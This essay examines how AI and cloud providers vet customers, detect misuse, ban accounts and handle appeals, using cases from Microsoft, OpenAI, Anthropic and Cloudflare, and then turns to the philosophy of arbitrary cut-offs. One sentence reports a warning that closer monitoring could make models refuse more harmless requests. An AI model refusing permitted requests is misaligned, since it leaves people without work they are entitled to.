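Verification makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the passwords that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require logins that resist phishing. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Organisations attest to these measures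 themselves, so a careless one could claim protections it doesn't have.

None of this stops an employee who passes every check and then misuses the model. Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Organisations with an existing exemption from data retention can take part without having their data stored, but this gives Anthropic less chance of spotting a rogue employee. Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with automated monitoring that keeps the data on the customer's own systems.

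In 2025 Anthropic was also paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

### Who decides who counts as a defender

Selective access lets AI companies influence which security firms get the best tools. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Anthropic now sells its own security product, so some applicants compete with the company that decides whether to give them access. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. A government might consider the same factors, but a company it refused could usually challenge the decision in court.

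The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access, because releasing the unrestricted model to everyone would help attackers and withholding it entirely would leave defenders with weaker tools. Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it lacked safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Outsiders could still write the criteria that companies apply. The nonprofit NTI has published a framework for one part of the field, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026).

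The US government already takes part in the most sensitive decisions. It works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access, months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This gives public officials a say but makes foreign defenders depend on Washington. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its verification programme would only partly solve that problem, because it accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality.

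Outsiders have few figures for judging how fairly the companies choose. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos, began in April with about 50 partners, and that Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries in June. These numbers don't show how many applicants to its verification programmes Anthropic has refused, or whether small firms and foreign ones fare worse. Anthropic could publish approval rates by organisation size and country without telling attackers anything useful.

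## How suspected breaches are found and decided

After approving a customer, a provider still has to notice if they break the rules. Suppose an engineer at the drone maker asks a chatbot for code that finds people in a camera image and steers the aircraft towards them. She may be working on a rescue drone or a weapon, and the provider has to work out which before deciding whether to close her account.

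### From a flag to a decision

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses automated systems to scan what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and looks for a pattern over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer investigation.

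The reviewer might be able to decide the engineer's case by reading her earlier messages. If she had just asked how to drop a life jacket from 20 metres, the reviewer would have good reason to dismiss the flag, but not if she had just asked how much a grenade weighs.

When OpenAI decides that an offence deserves a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Anthropic can start with a warning. One of its help pages lists "repeated violations" of the usage policy as a reason for a ban. Others include opening an account in a country where the company doesn't offer Claude.

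Some cases start with a complaint. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a source of cases alongside automated detection. Cloud companies mostly don't look at their customers' data, so they depend more on outsiders such as journalists.

Providers refer a few cases to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a much higher bar than for a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports and OpenAI sent 126,597.

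Software can find much of this material without a reviewer's judgment. In 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, it matched a file's digital fingerprint to one on a list of known images. Nobody has a comparable list of known targeting code, so someone has to read the engineer's messages.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months, and more than 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The 2024 figures in the table come from an earlier Anthropic report (2025).

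| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't break these bans down by reason, so readers can't tell how many were for weapons work or whether the rise means that more people are misusing Claude. Automated sign-ups could make up much of the total, because one person with a script can open thousands of accounts in a day.

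Appeals succeeded about three times as often in 2026 as in late 2025. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The number of wrongful bans is probably higher than the 42,000 overturned, because some people with a good case never appeal. If bans were wrong as often for users who didn't appeal as for those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because people who run accounts with scripts open new ones instead of appealing.

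To appeal, a user logs in to the banned account and fills in a form. It is hard to write a good appeal without knowing the reason for the ban. If the drone maker got a message as vague as the one Belo got when its 60 employees lost access to Claude, it might defend its camera software when the problem was an employee who had signed up from an unsupported country.

OpenAI also lets users appeal, but its *Trust & transparency* has no totals for bans or appeals. It does include totals for government requests for user data, including 146 requests for conversation content in the first half of 2026.

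### What companies disclose about enforcement

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their acceptable-use policies and 2 of 10 gave users a justification when they enforced them, as Klyman reports.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, scored 13 developers. It replaced the questions about justification and appeals with questions about how often companies enforce their policies and whether the rules vary by region, so it can't show whether more companies now explain their bans.

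All 13 developers disclosed who may use their models and for what. The Index has three other questions about acceptable use, covering enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences. The published scores imply that the companies together earned 19 of the 39 available points on these three questions. Anthropic earned all three of its points, OpenAI one and Meta none.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described enforcement by both human reviewers and automated systems, with penalties ranging from a warning to a temporary suspension to a ban. Wan and colleagues found far less detail in its documentation for a later model, o3. OpenAI's April 2026 account restores much of the missing detail, so the company would probably do better on this question now.

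Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall reflects stricter questions and a different set of companies. But companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers approached, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and Microsoft was among those that declined.

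A separate 2026 review by the nonprofit Partnership on AI covered more than 150 documents about 13 developers. According to Lucy Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review found that the public knows more than ever about how people use these models but still doesn't know how common serious incidents are. For now, individual cases are the best evidence of how providers decide.

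### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

SecurityWeek recounts that in 2025 the Associated Press and The Guardian published investigations into the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 6 August The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store files of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use and that it had asked the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

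In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had promised its customers privacy and that its investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages, not at the ministry's files. He wrote that these records supported "elements" of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

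Records like these can show that a customer stores an unusual amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Microsoft needed the newspaper's sources to interpret its own records, and Smith acknowledged that the sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft apparently acted on a strong probability without direct proof.

On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled particular subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In his memo, Smith explained the principle behind the decision, the kind of evidence behind it and what would continue, but he did not name the unit or say how many subscriptions it had lost.

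Microsoft took 50 days to act after the August report, which is reasonable for checking a serious accusation but gives a customer plenty of time to copy its files elsewhere. Unit 8200 may no longer have needed Microsoft's services by then. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, GeekWire reported. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

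### Two cases from OpenAI's misuse reports

OpenAI can read the kind of material that Microsoft refused to open. In February 2026, it announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that the user had been organizing a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user plan an influence campaign. But the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against opponents inside and outside China. OpenAI concluded from its evidence that Chinese law enforcement was making a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. If the user had asked only for help with the plan, OpenAI might have seen only a single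 refused request.

The ban may not have stopped the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) explains that operators of such campaigns typically combine AI with ordinary tools like websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's shorter summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that they may use different companies' models at different stages.

OpenAI went further against a network of scammers who used ChatGPT to make advertisements for jobs in Cambodia. It banned the accounts, passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and tried to make it harder for the scammers to return. The scammers' messages suggested that they had been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

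Sharing details of a banned customer makes the ban more effective because other providers can recognise the same people. But a customer banned by mistake might lose several services at once and not know which company started it.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

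According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), the company's automated systems detected a user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI said it banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

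After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after her name became public. A ban is also a weak response to someone who may be planning violence, because it protects the service but not the people the user might attack. If the ban works, the provider can no longer see what the user does next.

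OpenAI has since made its criteria for calling the police more flexible, to allow for dangerous users who might never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today. She dated the changes to "several months" before her letter, so they may have begun before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence, which might have alerted the police to this one in time.

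Looser criteria will also send the police to more people who were writing a thriller or venting about a boss. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even a very low error rate would affect many people. O'Leary promised more openness about referrals, but OpenAI's transparency page, which covers the first half of 2026, doesn't include the number of referrals.

Several lawsuits dispute the company's account. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued on 21 September, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also accuses the company's leaders of rejecting a staff recommendation.

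The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If the reviewers applied a threshold that was too high, OpenAI has already addressed the main fault by lowering it. If the reviewers wanted to call the police and executives overruled them, better criteria won't help much unless OpenAI also stops people responsible for its public image from making the decision.

Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because they haven't seen the conversations. OpenAI refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Its policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). That rule is a sensible way to protect users, but here it also protects OpenAI from scrutiny.

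Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### Customer size, publicity and wording

The table compares these four cases with Belo's. Where the provider did not identify a rule, it gives the most likely one.

| Case | What the provider knew | Rule | What it cut off | What continued | Explanation |
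|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft | Press reports and its own business records | Mass surveillance of civilians | Some storage and AI services | Cybersecurity work | Published memo |
| Chinese law enforcement user, OpenAI | The user's requests | Probably deception | The account | Possibly the campaign, with other tools | Published case study |
| Cambodian job scam, OpenAI | The scammers' conversations | Probably fraud | The network's accounts | Unknown | Published case study |
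| Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI | A flagged account and human review | Violence | One account | A second account | Letter and apology after the shooting |
| Belo, Anthropic | Undisclosed | Not identified | All access to Claude | Nothing on Claude | A message citing the policy |

The customer's size seems to best explain how severe the response was. Microsoft investigated a defence ministry for weeks and then removed only some of its services, while Belo lost all access. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" for ordinary users who use its tools to help commit violence. OpenAI told Amnesty International that if it finds the Pentagon breaking their agreement, it will "work with the Department to remediate", although it also claims the right to end the contract.

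Some of this difference has fairer explanations. A ministry buys many separate services, so a cloud company can withdraw only those involved in a breach, while a chatbot account is harder to divide. Cutting off a country's cybersecurity might also harm civilians. Parler doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it had millions of users and Amazon gave it about a day's notice. But Parler was presumably a small customer by Amazon's standards, and a provider may care more about how much a customer spends and its political influence than about how many users it has.

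Publicity does more to explain why Microsoft investigated at all. Smith wrote that the company had opposed mass surveillance of civilians for more than two decades, but Microsoft began this review only after The Guardian's report. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account long before anyone outside the company knew about it, and publicity later affected what OpenAI explained and promised.

The wording of the published policies explains the least about how these cases were decided. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance before and after the newspaper's report, and only the company's information changed. Internal criteria, which customers can't read, may matter more. By OpenAI's account, the outcome in Tumbler Ridge depended on its threshold for calling the police, not on its published ban on violence.

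Five cases can't establish any of this firmly. Companies choose what goes into their misuse reports, and journalists uncover only some of the rest. If Microsoft privately warned a large bank and the bank stopped, nobody outside would hear of it. Providers also don't usually announce investigations that found nothing wrong. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of customer size, since the largest customer used a cloud service and the smaller ones used chatbots. A fairer test would compare large and small customers who broke the same rule at the same company. Providers could make this possible by publishing their sanctions by type of customer and breach.

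### What providers cannot see

Each of these cases began because someone noticed something, but providers have little chance of noticing some kinds of use, such as those involving data that customers keep private. Microsoft could detect the ministry's heavy use of storage, but a film studio's archive might look much the same in its records. Without a leak, Microsoft would have had little reason to ask questions. Detection is even harder on classified networks, where a provider may not have usage records.

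Intermediaries also keep providers from seeing much of how their models are used. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack information from the companies that deploy their models about how much people use the models and for what. Anthropic says it uses fingerprint matching for abuse images on its own services, which may leave out people who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers.

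Even when a developer detects a breach through an intermediary, it may not be able to block only the person responsible. Suppose a homework app sends questions from 50,000 pupils through one account, and one pupil asks how to build a bomb. The developer can cut off the app, which blocks every pupil, or ask the app's owner to find the one who asked. The second option is fairer but works only if the owner keeps good records and answers quickly.

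With a downloaded model, none of the steps OpenAI describes can begin, because the model's developer has no conversations to scan. The developer learns of misuse only if someone reports it. If the drone maker ran a downloaded model on its own computers, its engineer could write targeting software for years without being flagged.

A customer can also divide a project among providers so that none sees enough to suspect a breach. The engineer could ask one chatbot to detect people, another to plan a flight path, and a downloaded model to release the payload. Each of the first two requests would look like ordinary drone work. Providers could share information, as OpenAI did about the scam network, but they would first need a reason to suspect her.

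Providers could see more of what customers do by monitoring them more closely, but Klyman warns that this could violate privacy or make models refuse more harmless requests. As a compromise, a cloud contract could let an independent auditor inspect a customer's files after a credible accusation. A hospital might accept that, but a defence ministry almost certainly would not.

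## Whether an arbitrary boundary can be justified

In August 2017 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, removed the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, from his company's network and told his staff in an email that "this was an arbitrary decision". Cloudflare protects websites from cyberattacks, including floods of traffic meant to knock them offline, and it then handled about a tenth of all internet requests. In the email, which Gizmodo published, Prince wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood, that the people behind the site were "assholes" and that nobody should have the power he had just used.

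Some other companies that dropped the site argued that it had broken their terms of service by inciting violence. HuffPost observed that Prince had admitted that interpreting such terms is often subjective, which the other companies would not do. A provider that refuses customers above a certain level of foreign ownership, or that demands "appropriate" human judgment over a weapon, could also be accused of drawing an arbitrary line, and whether it can defend itself depends on what "arbitrary" means.

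### Cloudflare's search for a policy

Prince gave the public a more specific reason than he gave his staff. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, he wrote that the site's team had claimed Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology, and that the company could not stay neutral after that. He relied on a contract term that let Cloudflare drop any customer at its sole discretion. He argued in the same post that due process requires decisions to be "public and not arbitrary", but his own decision met only the first half of that test. He also told Mashable, in an interview quoted by Verdict, that equally vile content was probably still on the network.

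In August 2019 a gunman killed more than 20 people in El Paso, Texas, after apparently posting a statement on 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum. This time Prince gave a reason that could apply to other sites. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan* he drew the line at platforms that "directly inspire tragic events and are lawless by design". He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law and didn't explain how little moderation makes a forum lawless. Cloudflare cut the forum off at midnight on the day it sent notice. Prince admitted that the hard part was defining a policy the company could enforce transparently and consistently.

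By 31 August 2022 Cloudflare had a fuller policy, which Prince and Alissa Starzak, its head of public policy, explained in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*. The rules depend on the service a customer uses. If Cloudflare hosts the content, it may remove anything harmful. If it only protects a site from attack, it acts on legal grounds, such as sanctions, court orders or content that is illegal in the United States. It usually goes to court to resist orders affecting its most basic services, such as the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses, because a restriction there takes effect worldwide. Prince and Starzak compared dropping a hateful site's protection to a fire department letting a bad person's house burn. They concluded that Cloudflare should not hold that power and doubted that it had been right to use it in 2017 and 2019.

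Three days later Cloudflare used it again, against Kiwi Farms, a forum known for stalking and harassment. Fortune (2022) reported that Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, had led an online campaign for the removal. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) denied acting directly because of the campaign. It cited an "immediate threat to human life" after 48 hours of escalating posts, and said the police were not keeping up with the danger. It added that the policy of 31 August still stood and that nobody should treat the decision as a precedent.

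Cloudflare also wrote in September that it should have waited for legal process in the two earlier cases. In December, its *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* (2022) nevertheless explained all three decisions by saying that the sites had inspired physical harm that neither the police nor better-placed companies had dealt with effectively. That reason fits 8chan and Kiwi Farms well but the Daily Stormer less so, because Prince had said in 2017 that the tipping point was the site's claim about Cloudflare.

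Cloudflare still favours neutrality for infrastructure. Its current policy page, *Our approach to abuse*, states that infrastructure services should generally be available whatever a site's content. In November 2026, its *Quad9's withdrawal from France* warned of the dangers of compulsory blocking through DNS, after Quad9, another DNS provider, had to leave the country.

### What "arbitrary" can mean

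People call a boundary arbitrary when its exact position could have been different, when whoever drew it gave no reason, or when it leads to different treatment of similar cases.

These faults can occur separately. A 30 mph speed limit is arbitrary only in its exact number, since 29 or 31 would do as well. The council can explain why the street needs a limit, and the police can apply it to every driver. A cloud company that closed every account opened on a Tuesday, and refused to discuss it, would be applying a rule consistently without explaining it. A reviewer might explain each decision carefully and still excuse large customers for conduct that gets small customers' accounts closed.

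When Prince dropped the Daily Stormer in 2017, Cloudflare hadn't drawn a line whose position could be disputed. The decision's faults were a poor reason and unequal treatment. The rationale he gave his staff was an insult, and the reason he gave the public had more to do with Cloudflare's reputation than with any harm the site did. If equally vile sites stayed, the Daily Stormer lost its protection for boasting about its provider, and saying that every boundary has to go somewhere would not justify that.

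The 2022 distinction between hosting and security is much less arbitrary. A host can delete one post and leave the rest of a website alone, while a security company can only expose the whole site to attackers. These actions differ in how well they work and how many other people they hurt, which gives Cloudflare a reason to treat the same post differently under the two services.

### The argument against drawing any line

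Suppose a provider refuses companies with at least 50% foreign ownership. Someone could object that this cut-off is unjustified, even if the provider explains it well.

1. Neighbouring cases, such as companies with 49% and 50% foreign ownership, don't differ in any way that matters.
2. A provider may treat two cases differently only if they differ in a way that matters.
3. Therefore the provider may not accept one neighbour and refuse the other, wherever it puts the line.

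Together, the two premises lead to an unacceptable conclusion, even though both sound reasonable. The provider could imagine a company in which a hostile army has no stake, then raise the army's share one percentage point at a time. After a hundred steps, it would have to treat a company the army owns outright the same as one the army has nothing to do with.

This is a version of the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) states it with grains of wheat. One grain isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never makes the difference, so it seems that no amount of wheat is a heap. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts with a heap of a million grains and removes one at a time, reaching the absurd result that one grain is a heap. The ownership argument also works in both directions, so a provider could use it to accept everybody or refuse everybody.

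Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Mahtani lists three popular theories, each with different implications for a provider. On the epistemic theory, a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but nobody can know that number. A provider who believed the same about dangerous ownership would have to guess the threshold. On the degree theory, "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed, and these small losses add up. This suggests a gradual response, in which a provider might ask questions above 10%, identify the owners above 25% and refuse the customer only above 50%. Each step would be less harsh, but the provider would have to justify three thresholds.

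Supervaluationism is closest to how providers reason. On this theory, there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word like "heap" precise, and a statement is true if it holds on all of them. "Some number of grains is the smallest heap" holds on all of them, while "the smallest heap has 412 grains" holds on only some. Similarly, a provider may have good reason to draw a line somewhere between 20% and 50% but no good reason to prefer 25% to 26%.

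The analogy is imperfect because a provider needs a justified policy rather than a true sentence. It also differs in that percentages are a precise stand-in for a vague concept, too much foreign influence.

The weak point in the argument against lines is its second premise, because having a rule can be a reason to treat neighbouring cases differently. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave an example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). It doesn't matter whether the law tells people to drive on the left or the right, but it matters very much that it picks one. Once it has, driving on the other side is dangerous.

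An ownership cut-off is only partly arbitrary, unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on, where both options are equally good. A 3% cut-off would exclude many ordinary companies with a few foreign shareholders, and a 95% cut-off would admit companies that a hostile state controls. A provider has reasons to reject these extremes and can choose a point between them by convention. It doesn't need to know exactly where the reasonable range ends, as long as its cut-off is well inside that range.

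This defence only works if the provider publishes the line and sticks to it. Drivers benefit from the rule of the road because they know which side to use and expect others to use it too. A provider that kept its cut-off secret, or waived it for customers who spent enough, would lose the predictability that justified choosing a point. So an arbitrary position can be defended only if the provider has a reason for the line and treats customers equally.

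A company just over the line can still complain that it is no more dangerous than one just under it, and it may well be right. The provider's best answer is that judging every company individually would be slower and less predictable, and would also produce mistakes. That is a good answer if crossing the line means filling in a form about shareholders, but a weaker one if it means losing the service.

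### An ownership cut-off

Hart accepted that no rule can settle every case in advance. In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is uncertain whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and attributed it to the limits of language and to rule-makers' inability to foresee every combination of facts. Until someone brings a toy car, the park's managers haven't decided how much quiet to give up for a child's fun.

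A percentage is precise, but the words around it are still vague. For example, a cut-off for "ownership" doesn't settle whether a lender owns part of a company if it can convert its loan into shares next year. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vagueness can't be eliminated from law and makes some, but not all, legal requirements indeterminate. He adds in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that the other resources lawyers use to interpret legal wording are commonly vague too. A cut-off therefore reduces the number of doubtful cases without eliminating them, and the term "substantial control", which usually accompanies a percentage, reintroduces some.

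The legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised a deeper objection to Hart, which Schauer (2008) discusses. Fuller imagined people putting a truck in perfect working order in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban on vehicles covered this one without asking what the ban was for. A rule about ownership can raise the same problem. Suppose a provider refuses companies that are majority-owned by Chinese citizens, because the Chinese state might compel the owners to share what they learn. A dissident who is still a Chinese citizen has fled to Canada and owns 60% of a software company there. The rule clearly covers her company, but refusing it probably wouldn't serve the rule's purpose, unless officials could pressure her family in China.

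A provider could let reviewers make an exception for her, but if they may consult the cut-off's purpose every time, it becomes a standard and is much less predictable. The provider could instead write a narrow exception for refugees. The cut-off would still be a rule, as Hart argued of rules that end with the word "unless".

Whether the extra drafting is worthwhile depends partly on how often the provider will use the rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when to pay for working out what a norm requires. With a rule, the authority does most of this work before anyone acts. With a standard, people have to predict what it requires and the authority decides afterwards, so much of the work is repeated in each case. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when

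number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule.

Suppose a precise ownership rule costs a cloud company $180,000 more to write than a ban on customers with "excessive foreign influence", but saves $900 in staff time on each customer. The rule pays for itself after 200 customers. If it also leads to one more wrong decision per 30 customers than a careful reviewer would make, at an average cost of $9,000 per mistake, the saving falls to $600 per customer and the company needs 300 customers to break even. Either number is small for a large cloud company, so a rule makes sense.

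Kaplow also separates when a norm gets its content from how detailed it is. The common complaint that rules are over-inclusive applies mainly to simple ones. A detailed rule could exempt refugees and pension funds, and a reviewer applying a standard in a hurry could make cruder distinctions than either a simple or a detailed rule.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason for preferring some points within the reasonable range. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each choice stood out, and people expected others to notice it too, though neither was better in itself. Such choices are now called focal points.

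Half is a focal point for ownership, and a shareholder with more than half the votes can usually outvote everyone else. A quarter stands out less, but it is familiar from American banking rules, so a customer may already have the paperwork. A provider that chose 37% would have none of these advantages, and people would reasonably wonder whether it had picked the number with a particular customer in mind.

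### "Appropriate human judgment"

The same considerations favour a standard for human control over weapons, though less strongly than providers might like. Hart thought rules work best where one feature of a case nearly always outweighs the others. His example is killing, because so few circumstances justify it that the law can list them as exceptions. Where circumstances vary too much, the law uses standards such as "due care". A driver who stops, looks and listens is usually taking due care, but not if a passenger is bleeding to death. Human judgment over weapons is more like due care, because the time available and the risk to bystanders differ so much between a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts tanks.

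Kaplow's comparison supports the same conclusion. If a provider reviews 12 weapons projects a year and a precise rule would save $5,000 on each, the provider would need three years to recover an extra drafting cost of $180,000. By then the weapons and the models would have changed, and the provider might have to rewrite the rule.

A vague standard can still guide people. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, defends this view in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* using an Ohio law that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Such a law makes a driver think about the rain and the children on the pavement, which a posted speed limit may not. Likewise, a commander who must ask whether her judgment is appropriate may think harder than one who need only press an approval button. Waldron's *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* suggests that guiding people this way may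 show more respect for their intelligence. It also gives the main objection, which is that people who must follow a standard may apply it differently from those who enforce it. A commander could honestly believe that setting a target type and a time limit was enough, and learn after the attack that the provider disagreed.

Customers can also exploit a standard. An army knows better than its supplier how much human supervision would slow its drones, so it can exaggerate the delay and bargain for less supervision.

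Hart described a way to reduce the unfairness. A legislature may require "safe systems" of work and impose no penalties until a specialist body has decided what that means for each industry. A provider could similarly agree with an army on what counts as appropriate judgment for a particular weapon before anyone uses it. This would give each customer something close to a rule while keeping the provider's general standard.

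Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) offers the best argument for a strict rule here. It observes that "no gas" is a simpler limit in war than "some gas", because "some" leaves open how much, where and against whom. The equivalent limit for weapons would require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI and the Pentagon both reject that limit, and it would rule out some useful missile defences. But a provider that gives it up needs another way to stop its restrictions from gradually loosening. An army that has permission to run a swarm for an hour may ask for 70 minutes, and then for 80. Each request differs little from the last, so a reviewer who compares it only with its predecessor will face the sorites paradox, with no clear point at which to refuse. She would do better to compare every request with the original reason for the time limit.

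### Precedent and OpenAI's "case law"

Precedent might combine the flexibility of a standard with some of the predictability of a rule. The decision-maker starts with a broad norm, settles cases as they arise, and decides later, similar cases the same way. OpenAI plans to do this with its national security principles, using "documented applications" to build a body of "case law".

Hart explained precedent with the example of a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to copy him. The boy has to work out which parts of what his father did matter, such as whether he must use the same hand. Courts face the same difficulty with earlier rulings. They can narrow a precedent by finding a relevant difference in the new case, or widen it by dropping a condition that no longer seems necessary. Even so, Hart thought that English courts had used precedent to produce many rules as definite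 as any statute.

People outside OpenAI can't learn from precedents they can't see, and the company has promised to share its precedents only internally, though it will also communicate any resulting changes to the principles. Internal precedents still have some value. A reviewer handling a new targeting request could look up how colleagues decided the last one, and an employee could object if an executive wanted to treat a favoured customer differently.

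Customers and the public would get much less from them. An army's lawyer couldn't argue that OpenAI had allowed a similar system for an ally, and a civil liberties group couldn't point out that a new surveillance project resembled one OpenAI had refused. Courts usually hear from two opposing sides before they set a precedent, but here the company and its customer may both want the project to go ahead, and the people it affects won't take part in the decision.

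OpenAI has good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full account of a targeting system could help an enemy. It could still publish short summaries without names, saying what kind of system it reviewed, what it decided and which facts mattered most. The American court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance releases some of its important opinions with the secret parts removed. OpenAI used to keep lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed, which gave ordinary developers some of the same information.

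Publishing reasons can give governments language to use against other customers. After Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, according to Prince and Starzak, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to have it drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications. A government can easily call a dissident group "lawless". This is a good argument for stating reasons narrowly, but hiding them would help little, because a government that sees a website vanish will know that Cloudflare can be persuaded, whatever the company writes.

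Cloudflare tried to limit the damage by denying that its decisions set precedents. If it meant that, victims of another forum who faced an equally urgent threat would have no basis for asking it to act again, and a forum that posed a milder threat couldn't use the Kiwi Farms case to argue that it was less dangerous. The company would have done better to accept the precedent and define it tightly.

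### Vagueness that suits the company

Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, explains broad wording less generously. She writes that AI companies' public descriptions of permitted military uses are "vague by design", and that vague, frequently changing policies let leaders preserve their "optionality", or freedom to take whatever deals they are offered. She adds that companies should be more candid with both their employees and the public.

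The companies can reasonably reply that they can't foresee what their models will do in a year or what customers will ask for, which is Hart's point about ignorance of the facts. A bad customer also knows exactly what to avoid when a ban is precise. If a provider banned software that "selects human targets", a customer could ask for software that ranks vehicles by who is probably inside.

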